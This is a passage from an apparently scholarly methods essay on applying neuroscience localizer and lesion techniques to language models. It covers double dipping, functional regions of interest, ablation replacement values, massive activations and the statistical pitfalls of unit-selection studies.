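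The average head's effect was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs as on the controls, so almost any head would pass the test. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model has 442 moral heads. When Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms, in the same format and with the same answer words, the ratio was 1.03. They therefore switched to measuring each head's share of the total effect on a pair, which removes any difference shared by all heads. A similar step would help with units, since a contrast that raises activity throughout a layer will make most of the layer's units significant.

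For a transformer, the effect size matters more than the p-value. It is most useful when compared with the effect size of the best units in an untrained copy of the model, with both measured on texts not used to select the units.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Measuring the selected units on separate data matters because selection favors units whose noise happens to strengthen the expected effect. If a researcher measures them on the same data, the same noise inflates the result. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis or double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the papers and couldn't tell whether another 20 contained one.

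Circular analysis can be hard to spot. In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues scanned people as they judged either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels that differed between conditions. Then they trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half, which looks like a proper test. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to about 75% for the type of object and to chance for the task.

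In a second demonstration, they simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. They located the region with a properly corrected test, selecting voxels by A minus D, and then tested A minus B on the same data. The difference was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, when a valid test would find one in about five.

The remedy is to split the data before selecting anything, then select on one part and measure on the other. Researchers with little data can use cross-validation, holding out a different part each time and repeating the selection from scratch. In a transformer with no selective units, the top 1% of units chosen using 120 sentences and 120 nonword strings would have an average d of about 0.34 on those texts and about zero on new ones.

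Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited four claimed parallels between brains and language models in 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Among other tests, they looked for single feed-forward neurons that respond to one concept, such as Paris or Einstein. In a representative model, selectivity (d′) fell from about 6 on the data used to find the neurons to about 2 on held-out data. A d′ of 2 is still high, but for several concepts the held-out value was lower than the value for pseudo-concepts.

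The held-out texts must also differ enough from the rest of the data. If one half of the data contains a false-belief story and the other contains a lightly edited copy, the two halves share incidental wording. Wilam built the prompts for each Python construct around eight basic patterns and held out whole patterns when testing probes.

Liga and colleagues also check for a subtler effect of selection. Any two sets of stimuli will spread their effects over the heads slightly differently, so heads selected on moral pairs will tend to favor other moral pairs, even if those heads have nothing to do with morality. Researchers can measure this bias by also selecting heads on the comparison pairs and seeing how strongly those heads favor the comparison pairs. When Liga and colleagues tested the ten heads they had selected in each model on new pairs, the heads had the same share of the effect for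 moral judgments as for judgments about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07).

### Choices that change the conclusion

Held-out data can't protect against every choice a researcher makes. Wu and colleagues showed each model the numbers 1 to 40 and looked for neurons that track magnitude. Number neurons in animal brains have bell-shaped responses that peak at a preferred number. When they ranked the models' neurons by linear correlation with the number, the top neurons in every model all had responses that rose or fell steadily as the number increased. But a neuron that peaks near 20 and falls off evenly on both sides has a linear correlation of about zero, so this ranking would miss it. When they ranked neurons by how well a curve fitted their responses, up to 43% of the top 30 were bell-shaped, although several Qwen models had none.

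Wu and colleagues looked for a double dissociation, in which silencing a model's Chinese neurons hurts its Chinese more than its English and silencing its English neurons does the opposite. They selected neurons by multiplying each activation by its gradient, which estimates how much the neuron affects the model's prediction error. Silencing the Chinese neurons had the predicted effect in all 17 models, but silencing the English neurons did so in only five, so only those five showed the double dissociation.

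Wu and colleagues then selected neurons in nine of the models by how much more strongly they fired for one language than for the other. Each half now held in seven of the nine. From these counts, the asymmetry between Chinese and English seems to have mostly disappeared, though Wu and colleagues describe it as reversed.

The original result can also be read more favorably. When Wu and colleagues added the two halves together, the combined effect was significant in all 17 models. Each half used only 12 test sentences per language, so some of the failures for English may reflect too little data. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because in seven models the English estimate was in the wrong direction.

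The only parallel that held in every model was a map of the world, in which a linear probe recovered latitude and longitude from activations at city names well above chance. Wu and colleagues attribute this consistency to the analysis, which requires no neuron selection or intervention. But their null used shuffled labels, which gave a score near zero. In *Dead Salmons*, the word embeddings of Pythia-160m already contained much of the same information, and most of it remained after passing through randomly initialized transformer blocks. The probe result is therefore robust evidence that the activations contain this information, but it reveals little about what the models compute.

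*Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* uses the term "vibration of the effect" for how much a result changes with arbitrary analysis options. In a localizer study, two ways to summarize tokens, signed or absolute activations, paired or unpaired tests and three cutoffs already give a researcher 24 possible analyses. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at p < 0.05 would be 71%. They overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Liga and colleagues limited their own choices by writing down their hypotheses, main analyses and how they would interpret each outcome before running any model on the new pairs.

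### What a result generalizes over

Transformer activations have no scan noise, so an error bar has to reflect variation in something else, such as texts, training runs or models. Researchers often don't say which. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the mistake of treating related observations, such as repeated measurements of one animal, as independent. Lazic found this mistake in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

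The same mistake is possible with transformers, because adding texts doesn't add models. If a researcher shows the same S texts to M models and averages the effect, the variance of that average is roughly

σ²(models) / M + σ²(texts) / S + σ²(rest) / (M × S)

where each σ² measures how much the effect varies from that source. More texts shrink the second and third terms but not the first. Suppose the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 between training runs. With one model, the standard error for a claim about training runs in general can't fall below 0.2, even with a million texts. With five runs, it can fall to about 0.09. A researcher with only one model can't even estimate the first term.

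Tests across units have a similar problem, because units in one network share the same inputs and training. The t of 25.4 mentioned earlier, for example, was computed over 598 units that aren't independent pieces of evidence.

Even a claim about texts applies only to texts of a similar kind. In Wilam's ranking of neurons, a median of 56 prompts gave almost the same scores as the full set of 720. But changing the mix of prompts, for example how deeply the code was nested or what surrounded it, moved the scores more than twice as far as drawing new prompts with the same mix. After the first few dozen texts, a researcher would probably learn more from a more varied set than from a larger one.

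Unit 211 in one training run has no particular relation to unit 211 in a run from a different random start, so researchers can't ask whether the same units are selective in both. They can still ask whether both runs contain strongly selective units, or whether silencing those units does similar damage.

Claims about language models in general need a varied set of models, and a simple count can exaggerate the variety. Liga and colleagues tested seven base models from three families, along with their instruction-tuned versions, for a total of 14. The distribution of the moral effect across heads in each base model correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 with that in its tuned version, so the 14 models provide closer to seven independent observations. Liga and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the phrase pairs, so the intervals show how much the result would vary with other pairs in these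 same models. Wu and colleagues likewise calculated theirs by resampling concepts or sentences within each model. Their 17 models include six sizes of Qwen3, but they point out that these are separate training runs and so can't isolate the effect of size.

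## Regions of interest: turning a contrast into a set of units

Once a contrast has scored every voxel or unit, researchers can fix the high-scoring ones as a region of interest (ROI) and test only that region on new material. This replaces thousands of tests with a few.

*Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) gives an example from vision. Epstein and Kanwisher had found a patch of cortex that responded much more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. They wanted to know whether it was responding to the many objects in a room or to the room's layout. They used the first experiment to define the region, then showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture rearranged at random. The region responded as strongly to empty rooms as to furnished ones, so the layout alone seemed to be enough to produce the response.

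### Why neuroscientists define regions in each person

Researchers can define an ROI by anatomy or by function. Anatomy works well for structures that are visible in a scan, such as the hippocampus. Most of the cortex has no visible borders, so researchers often align each brain to a standard template and use coordinates instead. But the same coordinates can fall in different functional areas in different people. Saxe and colleagues compare this to studying the Gulf Stream. Its path shifts by up to a hundred kilometers, so oceanographers have to find the current before they can sample it instead of relying on a fixed latitude and longitude.

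Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, measured how much language responses vary between people. They ran the sentences-minus-nonwords contrast in 25 people and counted how many had a significant response at each voxel in the standard template. The highest count was 18, reached by only two voxels in the whole brain. Within a region, the fine pattern of responses correlated at 0.52 on average between two halves of one person's data, but at only 0.10 between different people.

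Their solution combines a rough shared map with each person's own data. They divided the overlap map into 180 areas and kept the 16 in which at least 20 people had significant voxels. Within each area, a person's ROI was the set of voxels that were significant for that person. In one area of the left frontal lobe, the ROI covered about 15% of the area on average. In all 13 regions they finally accepted, the difference between sentences and nonwords was larger in these personal ROIs than in ROIs taken from a group average.

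Group averages can also lead to the wrong conclusion about what a region does. The *FAQ* from EvLab, Fedorenko's laboratory, describes voxels that respond to language but not at all to a spatial memory task. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, contains voxels like these and others that respond to many demanding tasks. An ROI based on the group average mixes the two kinds, so language and spatial memory appear to share a region.

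Karl Friston and colleagues criticized functional ROIs because they worried that a researcher who looks at one region will miss effects elsewhere and assume that everything inside the region behaves alike. Both worries also apply to transformers. In *Divide and conquer*, Saxe and colleagues replied that researchers can compare several regions, add a whole-brain analysis, and test whether a region is uniform. Friston and Henson (2006) responded in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* that only the practice of brain imaging would settle the debate.

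### From a ranking to a mask

In a transformer, the closest thing to an anatomical ROI is a layer. Earlier studies that compared models with brains often used whichever layer best predicted the brain data. A functional ROI can instead draw units from anywhere in the model. Researchers have to find it separately in each model, since two models have no matching coordinates at all. The procedure has four steps:

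1. Run the localizer and calculate t for every unit.
2. Rank the units and choose a cutoff, such as the top 1%.
3. Save the list of selected units, known as a mask, and don't change it again.
4. Run new texts and average the activations of the units in the mask for each condition.

With k units in the mask, the region's response to a condition c is

R(c) = (1/k) × Σ aᵢ(c)

where aᵢ(c) is the mean activation of unit i in that condition and the sum runs over the units in the mask.

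This average can mislead in two ways that rarely trouble neuroscientists. If the researcher ranked units by the absolute value of t, activation rises for the target condition in some units and falls in others, so the changes cancel out unless the researcher first flips the sign of the units that fall. Units also differ enormously in scale. If 1,309 units have an activation of 0.5 and one has an activation of 500, that one supplies 43% of the total. Dividing each unit's activation by its standard deviation in the localizer data prevents this.

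The brain procedure also has a spatial constraint that the transformer version lacks. In current practice, researchers take the top 10% of voxels within each of five areas, so every area contributes to the network (*Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, 2026). The top 1% of units across a whole transformer may come mostly from a few layers. Researchers can't draw equivalent areas in an ordinary transformer, although some have built models with a spatial layout.

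### A language network in 18 models

AlKhamissi and colleagues used this procedure in the most influential study of this kind. The published version uses ten of its 18 models in each experiment, none with more than 13 billion parameters. Each model's language network was the top 1% of its units, from 368 units in the smallest network to 2,048 in the largest. These units clustered in particular layers, and their distribution across layers changed little after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

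The researchers then recorded the language units' responses to new texts in four conditions: sentences, scrambled words, Jabberwocky sentences and scrambled nonwords. The human language network responds most to sentences, less to scrambled words and Jabberwocky, and least to nonwords. The models' language units showed a similar pattern, but randomly chosen units did not. The high response to sentences and the low response to nonwords mostly confirm that the selection worked. The intermediate conditions are more informative because the localizer didn't include them. The language units also responded less to arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences with the same number of tokens.

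To compare the units with brains more directly, AlKhamissi and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted fMRI responses in the human language network from unit activations, and tested it on held-out data. They used one dataset from five people who read 1,000 sentences and another from 15 people who read short passages. With masks of 0.03125% and 0.0625% of units, language units predicted brain responses significantly better than random units in both datasets. At 0.125% and 0.25%, they did so in only one. At 0.5% and at 1%, the mask size that defines the language network, they had no significant advantage in either. This is probably because information about a sentence is spread widely over the model, so a few hundred units of any sort contain enough of it for a linear model to use.

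The ablation results are much stronger. The researchers silenced the language units and tested the models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which measure knowledge of grammar, and on GLUE, a set of broader comprehension tasks. The table gives the mean of the ten models' individual accuracy scores.

| Units silenced | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 82.7% | 56.5% |
| Top 0.125% | 62.8% | 71.7% | 48.5% |
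| Top 0.25% | 53.9% | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Top 0.5% | 40.5% | 62.9% | 40.1% |
| Top 1% | 34.4% | 58.7% | 41.3% |
| Random 1% | 78.0% | 80.8% | 54.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, so silencing the top 1% of units removed most of the models' above-chance accuracy. Silencing also disrupted the models' writing. Given "The quick brown fox", all five intact models in a sample continued with the lazy dog, but Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" when its language units were silenced. Within GLUE, silencing hurt grammaticality and sentiment judgments much more than two of the inference tasks.

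These units clearly matter, but the experiment can't show that they matter only for language. People with severe aphasia can often still do arithmetic or reason about other people's beliefs. A language model, however, receives every task as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't understand the question when its language units are silenced. Damage to a basic operation that all text processing needs would cause the same failure. The mask may include a few outlier units with extreme activations, and silencing those could cause such damage.

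### Mixed results for reasoning and beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the arithmetic localizer to build masks for the multiple demand network, and the ten-story false-belief localizer to build masks for the theory of mind network. They tested ten instruction-tuned models and again silenced the top 1% of units.

The researchers tested the multiple demand units on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. If the units respond to mental demand, silencing them should lower scores most on the hardest problems. The researchers reported this pattern in three models, but their scores clearly support it in only one, Llama-2-13B, which lost 5.5 points on the hardest problems and gained 2.8 on the easiest. Phi-3.5-Mini, another of the three, lost 14 points on the easiest problems and under 5 on the hardest. Its score on the hardest problems had less room to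 fall, since it began only 7 points above guessing, so the test is inconclusive and doesn't support a demand network. In Qwen2.5-3B, silencing random units did as much damage as silencing the selected ones.

For theory of mind, the stimuli were stories in which someone moves an object while another character is present or absent. Four of the ten models showed signs of specialized units. In Mistral-7B, silencing the selected units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 79% to 64%, while silencing random units lowered it to 70%. In Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy fell from 51% to 18% in both cases. In Qwen2.5-3B, silencing random units lowered accuracy from 82% to 47%, while silencing the selected units lowered it only to 77%.

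The researchers suggest that using only ten stories as stimuli could partly explain why the theory of mind units were scattered over more layers than the others. But more stimuli may not be enough, since Jamaa and colleagues later reported further failures of both localizers.

### Do two abilities share the same units?

Once researchers have a mask for one ability, they can ask whether the same units also matter for another. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this for theory of mind and pragmatics. Pragmatics is the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or an indirect request. Brain imaging suggests that people use some of the same brain areas for both abilities.

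The researchers first compared behavior across 48 models and found that average accuracy on theory of mind tasks correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tasks at 0.68. Larger models tend to do better at both, which alone could produce the correlation. But after the researchers accounted for size and type of training, a model's theory of mind score still predicted its pragmatic accuracy better than its score on general language tests did.

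For the ablations, the researchers used 20 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and the four sets of localizer materials described earlier. Different combinations of materials and scoring methods gave eight masks per model. Each mask contained only units whose contrast was significant after correction, up to 1% of the model. The researchers set these units to zero and tested each model on 19 to 24 datasets. As a control, they silenced the same number of units with t values closest to zero.

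If the two abilities share units, silencing the units in the mask should impair both abilities more than silencing the control units does, without impairing general language ability. The table gives the estimated declines with 95% intervals. The last column covers BLiMP and a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Localizer | Theory of mind, beyond control units | Pragmatics, beyond control units | General language, compared with intact model |
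|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.63) | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64) |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
| Deceit and irony | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |
| Moral intent | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) |
| All eight masks | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) |

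The overall effects are small. Assuming the estimates are in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of regression, a decline of 0.06 would take a model from 70% accuracy to about 68.7%. The total decline from the intact models was 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics, so about three-quarters of each decline also occurred when the researchers silenced the least selective units.

Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared units suggestive, but it may be weaker than that. The economic-games mask had by far the largest effect, but it also damaged general language ability. Across all the masks, the researchers couldn't establish that masking harmed pragmatics more than general language (difference 0.17, interval −0.07 to 0.41). In a further test on 13 models, most masks did the greatest damage to entity tracking, which means keeping track of what is in which box after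 reading a description. A model needs to track objects and people to answer almost any question about a story, whether or not the story involves beliefs.

The researchers found it puzzling that the deceit-and-irony mask had no effect beyond that of the control units, since its materials are the closest to pragmatics. The localizer's format may explain this. Every story ended with the same question, whether the remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, and the researchers recorded activations just before the answer. The correct answer was "deceitful" or "ironic" in the target condition and "literal" or "meaningless" in the control, so the contrast could have selected units that prepare a particular answer word. The units were mostly in the last layers, which would also fit this explanation.

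### How large should the mask be?

The 1% cutoff isn't derived from the models, and the right size seems to vary greatly between them. In Gemma-2B, silencing only 46 language units (0.125%) cut accuracy on SyntaxGym from 80% to 38%. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the same percentage (163 units) had no effect, and silencing 1,310 units lowered accuracy only to 54%. A 1% mask could therefore include many irrelevant units in one model and miss important ones in another.

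Whether a localizer appears to work can also depend on the size of the mask. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested theory of mind masks of 1% and 2% on false-belief questions. In Mistral-7B, ablating the selected units reduced accuracy by 5 points more than ablating random units at 1%, and by 26 points more at 2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two ablations had almost the same effect at 1%, but at 2% ablating random units did much more damage, leaving accuracy at 60% compared with 90% for the selected units.

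Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with thresholds. *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI* (Van Kube, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of analyzing language scans because clinics commonly rely on arbitrary cutoffs. There is evidence, at least for the human language network, that taking the top 10% of voxels in each area gives much the same regions as a fixed significance threshold. Researchers haven't established anything similar for the top 1% of a transformer's units.

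Tsvilodub and colleagues select only significant units, up to a maximum of 1%. This rule is an improvement because it can return a small mask or an empty one. But with enough stimuli nearly every unit becomes significant, and then the maximum alone determines the mask's size. Reporting results over a range of sizes, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did for language, would be better, because a conclusion that holds only at 1% deserves little confidence.

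### Is there a region to find?

Every model has a top 1% of units, so a mask alone is not evidence of a specialized region. Fedorenko and colleagues put each of their 16 candidate regions through four tests. The region had to respond more to sentences than to nonwords in data they had not used to define it, and more to sentences than to a blank screen with a fixation point. The difference between sentences and nonwords also had to appear in a new group of people, and when people listened instead of reading. They kept the ten regions that passed all four tests and three that narrowly failed one, and dropped the other three.

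Studies of transformers have adopted parts of this. Tsvilodub and colleagues selected units using 90% of their stimuli and tested the contrast on the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times. The contrast was significant in at least eight of the ten rounds for masks that used the simple contrast, but in only five to seven for masks that required a unit to pass every comparison. As a control for their ablations, they used other units in the same trained model rather than an untrained copy, as did AlKhamissi and colleagues.

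A set of units can pass all of these tests and still not be a natural part of the model. If selectivity falls off smoothly from the highest-ranked unit to the lowest, the edge of the mask depends only on the researcher's choice of cutoff. Saxe and colleagues don't think fuzzy edges matter much in themselves, since Mount Fuji has no exact border either, though it does have a peak. A researcher can check for a peak in selectivity by plotting the effect sizes of all the units in order.

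How individual units in the region respond matters more, because the average can hide differences between them. Suppose a mask responds equally to sentences and to code. Its units might all respond to both, or half might respond only to sentences and half only to code, with the same average. Fedorenko and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their method, because fMRI can't separate groups of neurons that are finely mixed together. In a transformer, researchers can distinguish these cases by plotting each unit's response. This check should be routine because it takes almost no effort, though a single unit may still combine several features.

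A region can also be reliable without corresponding to one mental function. According to Saxe and colleagues, some frontal and parietal regions respond in so many kinds of task that the researchers who studied them argued against treating them as theoretical units. Those researchers could still use the regions to compare people and test hypotheses.

### What a name lets people infer

Researchers usually name a mask after its localizer, and the name shapes how they interpret later results. If the "theory of mind units" are active while a model reads a contract, researchers may conclude too readily that the model is thinking about what the parties believe. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference, which is reasoning from activity in a region to a mental process. In one of the paper's examples, researchers found that rats'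 reward areas were more active when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

The inference isn't logically valid, because a region that is active during one process may be active during many others. It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' theorem says how much:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates that a task involves language. Activity in the area was reported for 166 of the 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of the other 2,353 (8.5%), so it was about 2.3 times as likely in a language comparison as in any other. By the usual convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. If the probability that a task involves language was 50% beforehand, seeing Broca's area respond should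 raise it to 69%.

The ratio was 4.5 for a cubic region 4 millimeters wide but only 1.7 for one 40 millimeters wide. These regions were at fixed locations in a standard brain. In Broca's area, such regions mix language voxels with general-purpose ones, so regions defined in each person would probably support a stronger inference. A smaller mask might also do so, if the highest-ranked units are also the most selective.

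Researchers who study transformers can check how selective a mask is much more easily than Poldrack could, because they can run the model on thousands of varied texts instead of relying on a database of other people's scans. They can then measure how often the mask's units are active when the process in question seems unnecessary. A localizer measures this for only one control condition. If a theory of mind mask responds as much to recipes and train timetables as to stories about false beliefs, its activity is almost no evidence that the model is processing beliefs.

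Deciding which texts involve the process is harder. Poldrack had to rely on broad labels such as "language" and "memory", which describe tasks better than mental processes. With a model, even the task label is uncertain evidence of the process. A person who passes a false-belief test has probably reasoned about a belief, but a model might pass by tracking objects or recognizing a familiar type of story. The entity-tracking result is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

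Saxe and colleagues defend naming regions on the grounds that "a name is a tool, not a conclusion". That seems right, provided that researchers limit their claims to what the contrast supports. For example, if none of their regions responded to some other task, Fedorenko and colleagues would conclude only that the regions that process word and sentence meaning, which their localizer targets, don't respond to it. They wouldn't conclude that language and the task share no brain machinery.

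## Lesion tests: silencing the selected units

A unit can respond differently to two conditions without affecting anything the model writes. To test whether the selected units affect the output, researchers silence them and measure what the model can no longer do, much as neurologists learn from patients with brain damage. The ablations of language and theory of mind units described so far set the units to zero. This is the simplest method, but it can badly impair the model in ways unrelated to the units' function.

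### What to put in a unit's place

Later layers always receive a number from each unit, so silencing a unit means replacing its activation with another value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the replacement can impair the model in two ways. It deletes whatever the unit conveyed about the text, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later layers may then respond as if the text were different, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training.

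Suppose a unit's activation stays between 4 and 6 for any text. The unit carries little information, but later layers may have learned to rely on a value of about 5. Setting the activation to 5 would do almost no harm, while setting it to zero might do a lot.

To separate the two effects, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. A constant carries no information about the text, so zero and the best constant delete the same information, and any extra damage from zero must come from spoofing. They measured this extra damage for the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". The last column gives the result for the median component.

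| Method | Replacement value | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 11.1% |
| Mean ablation | Average over a set of texts | 33.0% |
| Resample ablation | Value from a text chosen at random | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual patching | Value from a matched text without the relevant information | 88.9% |

Spoofing therefore accounted for about 89% of the damage from zeroing and about two-thirds of the damage from using the mean. Using values from random texts did more harm than using the mean, probably because those values describe one particular wrong text.

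Patching in activations from a matched text came closest to the best constant. To study subject-verb agreement, for example, Hanna and colleagues replaced activations for "The keys on the cabinet" with those for "The key on the cabinet". It is much harder to write a matched text that removes only theory of mind, or only language.

Zeroing may be even more destructive in the residual stream than in a single attention head. A residual-stream unit holds a running total, so zeroing it erases what every earlier component wrote there. Zeroing a component can disrupt the model even if that component is irrelevant to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that preserving a model's performance required keeping more components when the rest were zeroed than when they were replaced with means.

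### Four activations that Llama 2 can't lose

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a typical activation has a size of about 0.2, but two coordinates reach around 2,600 and −1,500. They do so only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so a text has four massive activations, which appear in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

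When Sun and colleagues set these four activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Guessing would score about 40%. When they set the four activations to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. Zeroing four activations of ordinary size had no effect.

The four activations therefore carry almost no information about the text, yet the model can't work without them. Attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens where they occur, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses them as a fixed bias, a constant that it adds regardless of the input. Zeroing them would lower a model's score on a grammar test by disrupting the model as a whole, so the lower score wouldn't show that they have a specific role in grammar.

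Some models may tolerate the silencing better. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) points out that the original conclusions were based mainly on two Llama 2 models.

### Why random units are a weak control

Most researchers compare silencing the selected units with silencing the same number of random ones. If most units are as dispensable as the ordinary activations in Llama 2, silencing a random set will usually do little harm. A selected set that happens to include a few critical units will then look special, regardless of why the localizer picked them.

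Random sets can include critical units too. In the Llama 2 model, two coordinates have massive activations in 29 layers, which gives 58 units out of 131,072. A random 1% of units has a 44% chance of including at least one of the 58, and a random 5% has a 95% chance. Sun and colleagues zeroed both coordinates together, so zeroing a single unit may do less damage. But if a single unit matters, the result of a random ablation depends heavily on which units are drawn. This could explain why, in some of the theory of mind tests described earlier, ablating random units did far more damage than ablating the selected ones.

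A better control disables other units that match the selected ones on properties such as layer. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons that it had linked to parts of speech, about 1.1% of the model's feed-forward neurons. This changed the part of speech of the model's predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled in each layer. The difference can't be due to the selected neurons being in more sensitive layers, but it could still be due to their having larger activations.

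*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) handles sensitive layers differently. It removes parameters proportionally from every layer and type of component, so that no single layer bears most of the damage, and compares the result with random removal.

Sometimes the random control shows that the choice of units made no difference. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) describes damaged models whose picture naming resembled that of people with aphasia. Models with damage to random units matched the patients' overall results as well as models with damage to the same number of localizer-selected units did. The match depended instead on the settings that controlled the damage.

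### The objection from outlier units

Hanna and colleagues object to AlKhamissi and colleagues' language network. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing the values of these outlier units less precisely can be enough to ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a localizer based on differences in activation is prone to select these units because their activations are so large. If it does, zeroing them would break the model, which would look like the loss of a language network.

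They are right about the danger of zeroing, but the argument about selection is missing a step. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t, which doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies the difference between the means by 20, but it does the same to the standard error:

t = 20(mean_T − mean_C) / (20 × SE) = (mean_T − mean_C) / SE

An outlier therefore gets no advantage from its size. Like any other unit, it has to differ reliably between the two conditions.

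Some outliers could easily do so, because massive activations are nearly constant and a small shift is enough. The largest one in the Llama 2 model averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so a shift of 42, less than 2%, would give an effect size (d) of 0.30. For the same effect size, a typical unit with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would have to shift by almost half its mean. If the same small shift persisted from layer to layer, a localizer could select one coordinate up to 29 times. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that tokens with massive activations keep highly consistent patterns across layers, even for very different texts.

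Averaging over tokens can create a much larger difference. Suppose a unit's activation is 2,500 at the first token and close to zero everywhere else. Its average is about 2,500 divided by the number of tokens, so it depends on the length of the text. The arithmetic prompts in the earlier example have one token per digit and six others. A hard problem with two three-digit numbers therefore has 12 tokens and an average of 208, while an easy problem, with numbers up to 20, has 8 to 10 tokens and an average of 250 to 313. The unit separates the two conditions perfectly, and zeroing it might severely impair the model, even though it has nothing to do with arithmetic.

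The localizers for language and grammar use only the last token, which often avoids this problem. But *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the first full stop, or at a special marker if one opens the text. When the stimulus is one sentence, the first full stop is usually the last token, so researchers who use single sentences should report whether they added the marker.

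Other outlier units have large values at many tokens, so they could affect the last token in any text. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in the Llama 2 model, none in the same coordinates as the massive activations.

A simple, direct check would be to list the typical activation size of each selected unit, then repeat the ablation with the outliers left intact or held at their own means. If the damage disappeared, Hanna and colleagues would be right. Nobody seems to have published this check for the language network.

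### Silencing units for 67 grammatical phenomena

The closest thing to it is the shuffled-label control that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used in their study of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. With shuffled labels, the top 1% of units from two halves of the data overlapped by only 1.03%, close to the 1% expected by chance. They reasoned that if outliers dominated the selection, the same units would have ranked highest in both halves.

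This result rules out the simplest version of the objection. But the t-statistic doesn't depend on scale, so units with large activations should be no more likely to be selected under meaningless labels anyway. The control can't detect outlier units whose activations differ between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

The differences between the 67 masks are better evidence. Some pairs of phenomena shared only 0.05% of their units, and no unit in any model was in all 67 masks, so a fixed group of outliers can't account for every mask. It could account for some, since one unit in Gemma was selective for 52 phenomena. That unit might respond to grammatical errors in general or to improbable words, or it might be an outlier.

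To test whether the units matter, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected them using half of the sentence pairs. They then silenced these units and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in the other half. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across all phenomena and models.

| Share of units silenced | Replacement | Loss from selected units (points) | Loss from random units (points) |
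|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% | One overall mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Silencing the selected units clearly did more damage than silencing random ones at 1%, but most of that advantage was gone at 5%. The damage from random units rose more than sevenfold between the two sizes, possibly because larger sets are more likely to include critical units, although many small losses could also add up.

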